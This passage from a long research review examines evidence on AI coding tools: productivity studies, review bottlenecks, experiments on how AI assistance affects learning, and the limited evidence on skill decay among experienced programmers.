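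The programmers don't seem to have gamed the public target by splitting one change into three, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But AI may also write more lines than a job needs, and He and colleagues did not measure what the added code accomplished.

Two Microsoft studies also found that engineers completed more pull requests with AI, though the increases were smaller than the raw doubling. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimated that engineers who took up Claude Code or Copilot's command-line agent in January 2026 merged 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the effect did not clearly fade over four months. Heilman and colleagues compared each of 16,223 engineers' output from week to week. For the same hours of coding, engineers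 completed 40.5% more pull requests in the weeks they used Copilot most than in weeks they didn't use it, but they may have turned to Copilot when the work suited it. Both teams work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, as Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge.

### From code to releases to users

A pull request is still a measure of code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked at later stages of software production, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because someone who appears to avoid AI today may be using it privately.

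Commits rose by 40% with code completion, by 140% once developers added an agent that works alongside them, and by 180% with agents that work alone. The number of projects that developers contributed to rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%. These totals are sums of effects from separate groups of adopters. The 30% for releases leaves out agents that work alone, because they can't publish a release by themselves.

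People may adopt a new tool just as they enter a busy spell, which could make the tool seem to raise their output. To test this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular non-AI tool. Docker adopters' commits settled 23% above those of matched developers, compared with 109% for adopters of AI agents that work alongside the developer. Busy spells could therefore explain part of the rise in commits, but not most of it.

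The same paper reports that developers released between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet each month's new apps together attracted no more use in their first three months than those of earlier months had. The same was true of Android apps and Chrome extensions. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

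The extra apps may be poor, or people browsing app stores may have limited attention, and the data can't separate these explanations. Use is also only a rough measure of value. App stores leave out software that companies write for themselves, so a shop's discount rule would not appear there even if it pleased every customer.

### Why the work piles up at review

Part of the gap between code written and code released arises because writing code faster doesn't make review faster. Suppose a team has 100 working hours a week, and each change takes four hours to write and one to review. The team finishes 20 changes a week, spending 80 hours on writing and 20 on review. If agents halve the writing time but the team divides its hours as before, it writes 40 changes a week and still reviews only 20. The review queue then grows by 20 changes every week, and the team releases no more than it did before.

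AI assistance can move people from writing code to reviewing it. For example, a team that spends four hours writing each change and one hour reviewing it finishes 20 changes in 100 hours. If AI halves the writing time, the team finishes 33, a gain of two-thirds. But if reviewers then need two hours per change because no colleague wrote the code by hand, the team finishes only 25 and spends half its time on review. The team's output is then limited by its ability to check code, which deskilling would threaten.

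Demirer and colleagues express the same idea as a formula. If output at one stage grows by a factor *G*, and people put in the same effort as before at the next stage, output there grows by

```
[θ·G^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ),   where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ
```

Here θ is how strongly the next stage depends on what it receives, and σ is how easily extra material can stand in for human effort. They fitted both numbers to the code-completion results and got θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Starting from the measured rise in lines of code, one can apply the formula stage by stage:

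| What they counted | Code completion, measured | Code completion, from the formula | All kinds of tool, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | (starting point) | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +150% |
| Projects | +14% | +13% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +30% |

With these values, even an unlimited supply of output at one stage would raise output at the next by only 59%, if the people at that next stage did no more work than before. The formula fits the data decently, but this is only modest support for it, because it has two adjustable numbers and was fitted to five data points. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized. Agents did better than the formula predicts at several middle stages. They can test code and open pull requests as well as write code, so they also do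 some of the work at later stages.

At the company that doubled its pull requests, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because more developers were opening them. The number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mostly by relying on AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with at least one comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. AI-written changes that a person reviewed took about 20% longer to get from the reviewer's first look to the merge than other changes of similar size.

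Although there was less human review, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. This is weak evidence against the premise that people must catch the errors, because teams began using AI reviewers in the same months and only revert faults that somebody has noticed. The number of reverts per developer did rise, by about 1.4 times, because there was more code.

In many other projects, too, merged AI code hasn't been unusually troublesome in its first months. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) covers 37,623 pull requests from five commercial agents and matched human contributors, with 90 days of follow-up. No agent's code needed more maintenance per line than people's code. The agents differed, though. Developers reverted Codex's changes at half the human rate and Devin's at 1.3 times the human rate.

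Review queues are common elsewhere too. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that agents raised coding productivity more than they raised software output. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that requested changes nearly doubled, although pull requests were no larger than before. This suggests that reviews slowed partly because the drafts were worse, not only because there were more of them. The summary also mentions that some firms tightened their approval rules after outages, which could explain part of the rise in requested changes.

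AI code review may not help developers keep up with pull requests. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, many of whom liked AI review and thought it made them faster. But those who used it had as much trouble keeping up as those who didn't, according to Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the study. The survey doesn't show that AI review fails to help, because the teams that adopt it may be the ones with the worst backlogs.

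It is unclear how much human review has declined beyond individual firms. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that on GitHub projects in AI research and development, pull requests with traces of AI typically got a human review less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, so a few very prolific people may account for it.

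### Novices and experts

When AI assistants mainly completed code, less experienced developers seemed to gain the most from them, as both Peng et al. and Cui et al. found. Newer evidence is more mixed.

A study by He and colleagues found that junior, senior and more senior engineers made between 27% and 42% more pull requests after they adopted AI, with no significant difference between these groups. Managers' pull requests rose most, by about 86%, probably because many had been writing little code and AI let them start again. At Microsoft, Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that the most junior engineers and the senior managers gained more than people in the middle. Gains were especially large among newcomers in their first year, but newcomers speed up anyway as they settle in. He and colleagues also cite research in which the gains went mostly to experienced developers.

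In Demirer and colleagues' data, agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. The most active still gained more in absolute terms, about thirteen extra commits a week compared with about one, because they had averaged 20.7 commits a week and the least active only 0.4. The least active developers aren't necessarily the least experienced, since an expert who codes only occasionally would also be in that group.

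Measures of a junior developer's output also leave out the extra work for other people, such as the additional reviewing that Xu and colleagues found among core developers. If a junior developer opens twice as many pull requests, these measures count the increase but not the time a senior colleague spends checking them. One Microsoft developer thought agents suited senior people, who can divide up the work and review the results, and doubted that juniors who "don't know what they don't know" could use them as well. Output counts also don't measure whether the junior learned anything from the extra changes.

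### Why the studies disagree

The largest apparent conflict is between METR's finding of a 19% slowdown and the increases of 24% to 180% in later studies. Much of it arises because METR timed tasks that developers had chosen in advance, while the other studies counted code. The tools had also improved a great deal by the time of the later studies.

The age of the program seems to matter too. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised pull requests by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the rise was 12%, which could have been chance. METR's first group worked on old programs of about a million lines, where He and colleagues' results would also suggest little benefit. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause.

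The studies also differ in how long they followed programmers. An earlier study by He and colleagues found that open-source projects sped up after adopting Cursor, but the gain disappeared by the third month. The gain at Microsoft lasted through all four months of observation. At the company with the doubling target, output rose only about 12% when developers first used AI, then grew further as they used it more.

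Researchers disagree about the cause of that later growth. In one study, He and colleagues associate it with each developer's accumulated use of AI. They found no extra gain for AI users after any of three major model releases, though by the last release only 36 developers were still working without AI. Demirer and colleagues followed the earliest adopters of Claude Code and found that their output jumped when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, which suggests that better models caused the growth. The cause matters to a manager deciding how much to spend on training. If practice with the tools drives the gain, newcomers lack a skill that people who have used them for a year have, whereas better models would give newcomers most of the benefit on their first day.

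METR has proposed ways to measure more reliably how AI affects the time programmers take. It could pay more for short, intense experiments, or give everyone the same set task so that nobody can hold back jobs they'd hate to do without AI. Set tasks would solve that problem but lose the realism that made the first trial valuable.

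## What people learn when AI writes the code

People learning to program have always learned a lot without planning to. For example, a junior developer gets an error message, works out the cause, and recognizes it sooner the next time. If premises 4 and 5 are right, learners who let AI write their code miss this practice and understand code less well as a result. Several experiments have tested this by giving AI to only some learners.

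### A new library in 35 minutes

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which Anthropic backed. The researchers recruited 52 people who had used Python at least weekly for over a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program does other work while it waits for something slow. For example, a shop's website can keep serving other customers while it waits for the payment company to approve a card.

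After a short warm-up without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes to write two programs: a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everyone had instructions, starter code and web search. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could produce a complete, correct answer to either task.

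Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without using AI. They had to find errors, say what pieces of code do, and explain ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin left out code-writing questions because a programmer can fix syntax errors with a quick search.

The AI group averaged 50% and the no-AI group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The difference is 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01), so a person picked at random from the no-AI group would outscore one from the AI group about 70% of the time. The trial is much better evidence that AI users learned less than it is of the size of the gap, because with only 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

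In exchange, AI users finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). However, all of them finished both tasks, while four people in the other group did not. Some AI users spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin report that the AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. People often quote the result as "17% lower", probably from subtracting 50 from 67, but the chart in Anthropic's summary puts the no-AI group at about 65%, which fits 15 better. Both figures are in percentage points, and relative to the no-AI group's score, the AI group scored about a quarter lower.

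The largest gap was in the debugging questions and the smallest in code reading. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown, but their explanation for it is plausible. Both groups saw a good deal of Trio code during the tasks, but the people without AI ran into more errors, a median of three each compared with one for those with AI. Several of the errors involved ideas that the quiz tested, such as calling a function without waiting for its result. Only two of the 12 people who finished both tasks without an error had worked without AI.

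These counts support premise 5, since the assistant removed debugging practice. They support premise 4 less firmly because, although the people who encountered more errors also learned more, nobody varied the number of errors while holding everything else constant.

Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, yet 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. The no-AI group scored higher at every level of experience, although only four people had coded for three years or less. So the result concerns any programmer learning an unfamiliar tool, but it is not good evidence about complete beginners.

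Experiments like this are hard to run because people cheat. In two pilot studies, 35% and then about 25% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin then changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. In a later pilot with 20 people, the learning loss was 1.7 standard deviations, more than twice that of the main trial, but many people in the no-AI group had lost time on Python syntax, so the researchers gave everyone syntax hints in the main trial.

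### Six ways of using the assistant

The average hides very different results among the AI users. From the screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the 26 into six patterns:

| Pattern | What the participants did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated AI debugging | Asked the AI again and again to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Growing reliance | Began with a question or two, then let the AI write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
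| Delegation | Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Conceptual questions | Asked only about ideas and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Code with explanations | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Generation, then questions | Had the AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three patterns averaged 69%, about the same as people who had no AI. This does not establish that programmers who delegate can keep learning by asking a few questions afterwards.

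The data can't support that conclusion, because participants chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already half understood asynchronous programming could ask a good question about it and would also do well on the quiz. Repeated debugging may be a result of confusion rather than its cause, since someone who is lost has to keep asking for help. The groups are also tiny. The 86% is the average of two people, and a third who scored 40% would have lowered it to 71%. Anthropic makes no causal claim about the patterns in its summary either.

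Among the AI users, nine people pasted the assistant's code and nine typed it out by hand, which took longer. The two groups' quiz scores did not differ noticeably. Typing alone seems to teach very little, so if writing code teaches people to read it, the benefit probably comes from deciding what to write.

### Repairing a program after the AI is gone

In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) used a test that was closer than a quiz to the work of fixing one's own broken program. The 78 participants were undergraduates in computing and related subjects and recent graduates of coding bootcamps. They knew basic JavaScript but had never worked professionally with React, the framework used for the task.

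Participants had 90 minutes to build a web application in which students choose their courses. One group of 26 worked by hand with the official documentation. Another used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the Cursor editor without restrictions. The third used the same assistant but had to explain the assistant's code before the editor would accept it. In automatic tests of the finished applications, the by-hand group scored 65%, the unrestricted group 92% and the explanation group 89%.

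Then the experimenter switched off the AI and planted a fault in each participant's program. In simplified form, the working code was:

```
reply = await fetch('/enroll')
if (reply.ok) showCourse()
else undo()
```

This code sends the student's choice of course to the server and shows the course only if the server accepts it. The damaged version showed the course immediately, without waiting to check whether the server had accepted it. If the server had not saved the course, it vanished when the student refreshed the page. Participants had 30 minutes to find and fix the bug.

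Of the 26 unrestricted AI users, 20 failed (77%). Ten failed in the explanation group (39%), and 8 failed in the by-hand group, which did not use AI (31%). The paper's abstract leaves out the by-hand figure, which readers need to judge how much of the 77% failure rate might be due to AI.

The difference between the two AI groups is more trustworthy than the comparison with the by-hand group, because the AI groups started the repair with programs of similar quality. Everyone in the AI groups had a working enrollment feature before the experimenter broke it. The by-hand group had met only 42% of the application's requirements when time ran out, so some of its members may have had less code to search.

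### How the explanation requirement works

Sankaranarayanan built the requirement as an add-on to the editor. Whenever two or more lines, or at least 50 characters, appeared at once, the add-on treated them as AI-written and blocked the change. It opened a window where the participant had to explain the code's causal logic and how it handled "state updates", meaning changes to the information the application keeps. A second AI model, GPT-4o, graded the explanation from 1 to 5.

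An answer needed a score of 3 to pass. Saying that clicking a button adds the course and updates the page earned a 1, because it only describes what the user sees. To earn a 3, a participant had to explain, for example, that the code waits for the database to confirm before it changes the list, so that the screen and the database stay consistent. After a failed attempt, the grader asked two or three guiding questions without revealing the answer, and the participant tried again.

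On average, each participant saw the window 6.6 times and needed 2.4 attempts to get past it. Of the rejected answers, 62% only repeated the prompt or the names of variables. The group took about 65 minutes to build the application, compared with 48 for unrestricted users and 88 for people working by hand. At first, 72% of the group called the requirement annoying or an obstacle, but 64% of those who later repaired the fault said it was the only reason they knew where to look.

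That last figure may overstate the benefit of explaining. The questions in the window were always about state updates, and the experimenter planted a fault in a state update. The sample answer that earned a 3 was about waiting for the database, which the damaged code no longer did. The explanation group had in effect practised for the repair task, and their advantage might have been smaller if the fault had been in, say, the part of the program that detects clashing timetables. As Sankaranarayanan acknowledges, the experiment also doesn't separate the effect of explaining from the effect of the delay it caused. The explanation group spent 36 minutes actively thinking about the code, and the unrestricted group spent 18.5.

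Even so, the experiment counts against the strictest reading of premise 4. People in the explanation group wrote little of their code, yet they repaired the fault nearly as often as people who wrote all of theirs. Working out why the code does what it does may be enough, whoever wrote it. With 26 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points, so the result is promising but needs to be repeated with a wider range of faults.

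### Agents and knowledge of one's own program

Shen and Tamkin expected coding agents to harm learning more than the chat assistant in their study did, since agents leave people even less to do. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (*(Im)Paired Programming*, 2026) have since compared an agent with a much more limited chatbot. They asked 54 computer science students to build a variation on tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half had an agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general examples of up to five lines, so those students had to write or adapt all the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

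The students then answered 12 questions about their own programs without looking at the code. The questions covered which functions the code contained, what a given part was for, and what would happen if someone changed it. The agent users scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. Nobody had told them to expect questions, so they had no special reason to study what the agent wrote.

Shen and Tamkin's Trio quiz tested knowledge of a library, which programmers can use in their next job, while Balepur and colleagues tested knowledge of one program, which is closer to what Naur called the program's theory. AI users did worse on both.

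However, knowing less about their programs did not clearly stop the agent users from changing them. In a final task, all the students had 20 minutes to add features such as a reset button and a new way to win, this time with only the limited chatbot. Former agent users did slightly better than the others. But they started from better code, and when Balepur and colleagues adjusted for its quality, the other students came out ahead. The adjustment helps explain why the two groups performed similarly, but it needs careful interpretation because the better starting code was itself an effect of using the agent. These results give a manager who only wants the new features no reason to take the agent away.

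With the agent, it was also harder to tell from a finished game how much a student knew. Students who did well on an earlier quiz about web programming built more accurate games than weaker students among chatbot users, but equally accurate ones among agent users. The stronger agent users still understood their code better, so a teacher or employer who looks only at a finished program may miss that difference.

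The pattern is similar among beginners. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave first-year students three exercises in C. Of the 55 students in the analysis, 29 could use ChatGPT-4.5 and 26 could use Google with its AI features turned off. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the exercises and the Google group 69%, but on a recall test straight afterwards the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the Google group 53%. When asked to recall one line from the code they had just submitted, 48% of the ChatGPT group could do so accurately, compared with 85% of the Google group.

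It is unclear how much of this comes from using AI and how much from finishing early. ChatGPT users spent about 16 minutes on the exercises and the others 24. Bergh and Vassar point out that they can't separate the effects of deeper thinking and longer exposure in their data. The distinction may not matter much for a student's education, because AI is meant to save time. But it would matter to someone designing a remedy, who could either make students slow down or give them more exercises in the time saved.

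Researchers have also looked for physical signs of reduced effort. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) recorded students' brain activity, eye movements, sweat and heart rate while they programmed with and without AI. One ratio of brain rhythms was lower with AI during the first task, and students blinked more with AI during the second. Both changes are consistent with less mental effort, but neither appeared in both tasks, and the study did not test what the students learned. In Bergh and Vassar's experiment, students who worked without AI reported a steeper rise in mental effort as the exercises got harder, but pupil size and heart rate showed no significant difference.

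### Courses, exams and delayed tests

Measured over whole courses, the harm largely disappears. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, pooled 23 studies of programming. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which, like the figures above, counts in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Average effect of AI | 95% interval |
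|---|---|---|
| Productivity, all studies | +0.33 | 0.09 to 0.58 |
| Learning, all studies | +0.14 | −0.18 to 0.47 |
| Learning, AI barred from the exam | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |
| Learning, AI allowed in the exam | +0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |

The learning figures come from ten studies with 1,069 participants, from middle school to university. On average, AI had no clear effect on exam results. This average means little, though, because results varied between studies far more than chance would explain (I² = 86%). Taken at face value, the estimated spread implies that the true effect ranges from about −0.8 in some settings to +1.1 in others.

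Much of the disagreement comes from whether students could use AI in the exam. Those who could did far better than students without it, but their scores measure what a student and an AI can do together. Maier and colleagues rated all three studies that allowed this at high or critical risk of bias. Only the exams without AI are relevant to premise 4, and the average effect in those was close to zero.

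That result seems to contradict the trials with quizzes, all of which appeared after the meta-analysis stopped collecting studies in December 2025. The loss of 0.74 in the Trio experiment is well outside the interval of −0.36 to 0.24. Students on a course have teachers, weeks of practice and a grade at stake, and they may do a lot of work without AI even when it is allowed. Any of these could protect their learning. Course length did not explain the differences between studies, but ten studies are too few for a strong test.

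Most of the course studies did not randomly assign individual students to use AI or not, and Maier and colleagues rated six of the eleven learning results at high or critical risk of bias. They also found no study of learning among working developers. So the evidence is compatible with AI doing no harm in a well-run course but considerable harm to a developer learning a new library in an afternoon.

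Delayed tests might show whether the early losses last. Bergh and Vassar asked their students the same recall questions again after 48 hours. ChatGPT users scored 39% and the others 52%, so the gap had neither grown nor closed. In an earlier trial, summarized in *It's Complicated* (2026), Kazemitabaar and colleagues taught programming to 69 learners aged 10 to 17. Those with an AI code generator did better while practicing, but when tested without it, both immediately and a week later, they did not differ significantly from the others in overall correctness.

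These two results may differ because people used AI differently or because the tests measured different things, since remembering the details of an exercise is different from being able to program. Two days and one week are also short periods. According to *It's Complicated*, a review of AI tools that adapt to each computing student found that most studies lasted a single semester, so longer-term retention was largely unknown. No study has measured what junior developers learn in their first two years of working with an AI agent.

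One classroom trial tested students after a longer delay. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) reports that brief instruction taught students in an introductory course to write prompts that help them learn. The students took a further test on paper, without AI, about six weeks after the lesson. But the trial compared four versions of the lesson and had no group that learned to program without AI, so it can't show how AI affects learning. It also doesn't show whether students who write better prompts become better programmers.

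### Ways of using AI that keep the learning

The usual advice to learners is to ask the AI for explanations instead of finished code. The studies support this, but mostly by comparing people who chose for themselves how to use the AI. In Sankaranarayanan's unrestricted group, the six who repaired the fault had asked an average of 4.2 questions about why the code worked as it did, while those who failed had asked an average of 0.4. The six may have been better or more curious programmers to begin with.

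Balepur and colleagues found similar differences among their agent users. Those who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time answered 78% of the questions about their code correctly, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by typing another prompt. But the careful reviewers had also done better on an earlier web programming quiz. Comparing students by how they prompted is slightly fairer, because their prior scores were similar. Those who translated the task into technical terms scored 74%, and those who pasted in the task's wording scored 65%. Even the students who reviewed every file scored below the average of the chatbot users, who had written their own code.

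Experiments that randomly assign people to a way of working give better evidence. The test of the explanation requirement is one example, though the requirement gave people practice at what the repair task tested. In another, *AI Cosmos* (2026), 54 learners used the same AI model in one of three settings: an ordinary chat, one with the model set up as a teacher, and one that added a workbench for writing, running and debugging code. The workbench group improved most on new problems, among both low and high initial scorers. We would expect this from premise 4, since the workbench gave learners room to practise. The groups had 17 to 19 people each, so the study only suggests that a tool's design matters. Because every group used AI, it can't show whether the best design beats ordinary practice without AI.

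Trying to learn from an AI assistant does not always work. One of Bergh and Vassar's students tried to use ChatGPT as a tutor, asking it for questions and hints instead of solutions. The conversation became repetitive and contradictory, and the student ran out of time on the second exercise and never started the third. Students who pasted in the exercise and handed in the answer did not have these problems. Companies now offer learning modes meant to improve tutoring, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode and the learning mode in Claude Code, but none of these trials tested one.

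A requirement is more reliable than a habit only if people can't get round it. Sankaranarayanan's add-on detected participants' attempts to edit their files directly, and the experimenters monitored the session. Outside a study, a learner in a hurry could ask another AI to write the explanation.

### Haste, older models and knowledge that may no longer matter

Participants in the Trio experiment were in a hurry too. Anthropic says they knew a quiz was coming, but the instructions encouraged them to work as fast as possible, and everyone received $150 whatever they learned. A developer who will need Trio for the next year has a much better reason to read the AI's code carefully. But hurry is common at work. Engineers whose chief technology officer has told them to double their pull requests probably work in conditions more like the experiment than a programming course.

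All of these experiments also used models far weaker than today's, though that matters less here than it would in a study of productivity. GPT-4o could already produce complete answers to both Trio tasks, so a stronger model would not have spared participants much more work. Newer models may explain code better, which would help people who ask for explanations. They may also write code that is easier to understand. In Balepur and colleagues' study, agent users whose programs had fewer lines and comments understood them better, though this too is only a correlation.

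A harder objection is that the tests measured knowledge programmers no longer need. An agent can write code that uses Trio, so a developer can maintain such a program without remembering how the library works. Sankaranarayanan's participants had to repair their programs without AI, but a developer at work would tell an agent that courses disappeared after a refresh, and the agent might well fix the fault in a minute. The exams that allowed AI are arguably more realistic for developers who always have an agent available.

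This objection holds for details of syntax, and probably for some of what the recall tests measured. It is weaker for the knowledge a person needs to supervise an agent. Someone has to notice that courses are vanishing before anyone can ask an agent to fix the problem. A fair test would give everyone AI for a code review, then check whether people who had learned with AI missed more faults than people who had learned without it. None of these trials did that. The debugging questions in the Trio quiz come closest, and AI users fell furthest behind on those.

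The Trio quiz and the repair task also both involved the idea that a program must wait for an answer before acting on it, which is useful well beyond either tool. An online shop breaks this rule if it shows "order confirmed" before the payment company has replied. The page still looks correct when the connection is fast and the card is valid. A developer who has once spent half an hour on this kind of fault will think to ask the agent what happens when the card is declined.

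## Whether programmers lose skills they already had

Learning trials can't show whether experienced programmers are getting worse. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's trial were new to the Trio library, so they had no knowledge of it to lose. The shop's senior developer, by contrast, could find a billing fault unaided in 2022, and his employer needs to know whether he still could after several years of handing such jobs to an agent.

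### What would show skill decay

A good test would start by measuring how many faults skilled programmers can find in a set of programs without AI. One group would then work with AI agents for a year or two while a similar group kept writing and debugging by hand. Both groups would then repeat the exercise, again without AI, on new programs of similar difficulty.

Suppose the agent users find 8 of 10 faults in the first test and 5 in the second, while the comparison group goes from 8 to 7. The second test was probably a little harder, so agent use accounts for only two faults of the three-fault drop. Researchers need the comparison group to avoid attributing the whole drop to AI. They also need the first test, because from the second test's scores of 5 and 7 alone they could not tell whether the agent users had been weaker from the start.

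A third test, after a few weeks of practice by hand, would help show whether fading skills come back. One engineer in the Anthropic staff study expected that they would if they were needed. If they come back within two weeks, a company can plan for that, but there would be no time to practise before fixing an urgent problem such as a payment system failure.

Searches found no test like this among working programmers. For software engineering, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists only industry data and self-reports, and describes causal evidence as "pending". A comparison group would also be hard to recruit now that nine in ten professional developers use agents every week. METR's participants held back single tasks they didn't want to do by hand, and this test would require programmers to give up AI for a year.

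Many programmers have taken several employers' coding tests over the years, but recent scores are weak evidence of whether they have kept their skills unless somebody watched them take the test. When the World Bank tried AI agents on its coding tests in R and Stata, two tools for data analysis, the agents scored between 77% and 81%, so a programmer who had forgotten nearly everything could use AI to hand in work of that standard.

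### Contest ratings

Competitive programmers come closest to having repeated test scores. On the website Codeforces, people solve programming puzzles under a time limit, and their ratings rise and fall with their results, much as in chess. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025.

Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it from how people practiced. Someone who pastes in AI-written answers should solve more puzzles on the first attempt, need fewer attempts per puzzle, and make fewer quick retries after a failure. Among users with no link to two elite contests that bar AI, those who fit this pattern more closely improved less after ChatGPT came out. A one-standard-deviation closer fit was associated with a gain about 18 points smaller, compared with an average gain of about 300.

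This is slower growth, which Yao explicitly distinguishes from decay of skill already formed. Competitors who started between 2015 and 2018 trained before AI tools existed, so they are the relevant group for decay. Among them, the AI-like pattern had no clear connection with rating changes. Some of them reached the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest between 2023 and 2025, where they had to work without AI. Finalists who had shifted further toward the pattern were on teams that solved about as many problems as the other finalists' teams.

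These results may not be as reassuring as they appear, for several reasons. Established users did not change how they practiced when ChatGPT came out, so the pattern in this group may not reflect AI use at all. Anyone whose skills had badly decayed would probably not have reached the finals. Ratings are relative, so they would stay the same if AI made every contestant equally worse. Contestants could also use AI during rated contests. Codeforces restricted this only in September 2024 and cannot check whether people comply.

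### Outages and bans

Outages of AI services are small natural experiments. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, matched a registry of AI outages with public records of cryptocurrency trading, which include every release of a new trading program. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of accounts on the Ethereum network releasing new programs fell to about two-thirds of its normal level. It was just as low two days later and rebounded on the third day. Trading bots that were already running kept operating as usual.

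These developers evidently rely on AI, but the figures provide almost no evidence of what they could do without it. A programmer who could finish the job by hand in two days still has good reason to wait eight hours for the service to come back.

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared the output of GitHub users in Italy with that of users in Austria, France and Spain. Overall output didn't change significantly over the first four working days of the ban. People with newer accounts were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two days, while those with older accounts became slightly less likely to close issues (reports of bugs and requests for changes). *Beyond Code* (2025) studied the same ban over a longer period, with different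 comparison countries, and found that access to ChatGPT raised developers' productivity by 6.4%.

The disagreement hardly matters here, because ChatGPT had been available for only four months when the ban began, which is little time for anyone to forget how to program. GitHub Copilot also still worked in Italy, and people could bypass the ban.

The outage and Italian figures also don't show whether skills have decayed, because they compare work with AI to work without it, and a large gap may only mean that AI is very helpful. To detect decay, a researcher has to compare people's work without AI now with their work without AI before they started using it. Yao reports that Brynjolfsson and colleagues made this comparison at a call center and found that when the AI assistant failed, workers who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. They had apparently learned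 from the assistant. A programmer may learn less from an agent that does a whole job while he does something else.

### What programmers say they have lost

Programmers' own accounts are much gloomier. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of developers' online discussions, includes skill atrophy among the themes they raise. Appiah (2026), in *Developer Productivity in the Age of Generative AI*, interviewed 12 senior engineers and found anxiety about deskilling even among those who felt AI gave them more autonomy. Vella and Blincoe asked about skill development in both of their surveys, six months apart, but their paper omits the answers, which would have shown whether the same engineers grew more worried over time.

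The accounts describe several kinds of loss. *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* (Srinivasa Desikan, 2026) describes the developer Namanyay Goel, who realized during a ChatGPT outage that he had stopped reading documentation. He had got used to pasting error messages into a chatbot instead of working out what they meant. Goel had lost a habit, and he could well lose the ability as a result, but he might still have understood the next error message if he had read it.

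The same essay quotes a junior engineer in San Francisco who had become "basically a proxy to Claude Code". He grieved that a skill he had spent years building was now available to anyone. His grief was about the skill's value, which can collapse even if the skill itself does not decline.

Reluctance to work without AI is even weaker evidence of skill loss, because people can dislike doing a task without a tool and still know how to do it. This may have been true of METR's developers who held back tasks. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) reports on a diary study in which knowledge workers gave up chatbots for four days. Such a study can show where people have come to depend on AI, but finding out whether they had become worse at their work would require testing it.

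So many similar accounts are some evidence of skill loss. Programmers can notice when they can no longer write a familiar piece of code, as Malouf did in his coding test. But they don't notice the faults they fail to find, so they are least able to judge their own skill at finding faults, which is the skill that matters most for supervising AI.

### Doctors who worked with AI for three months

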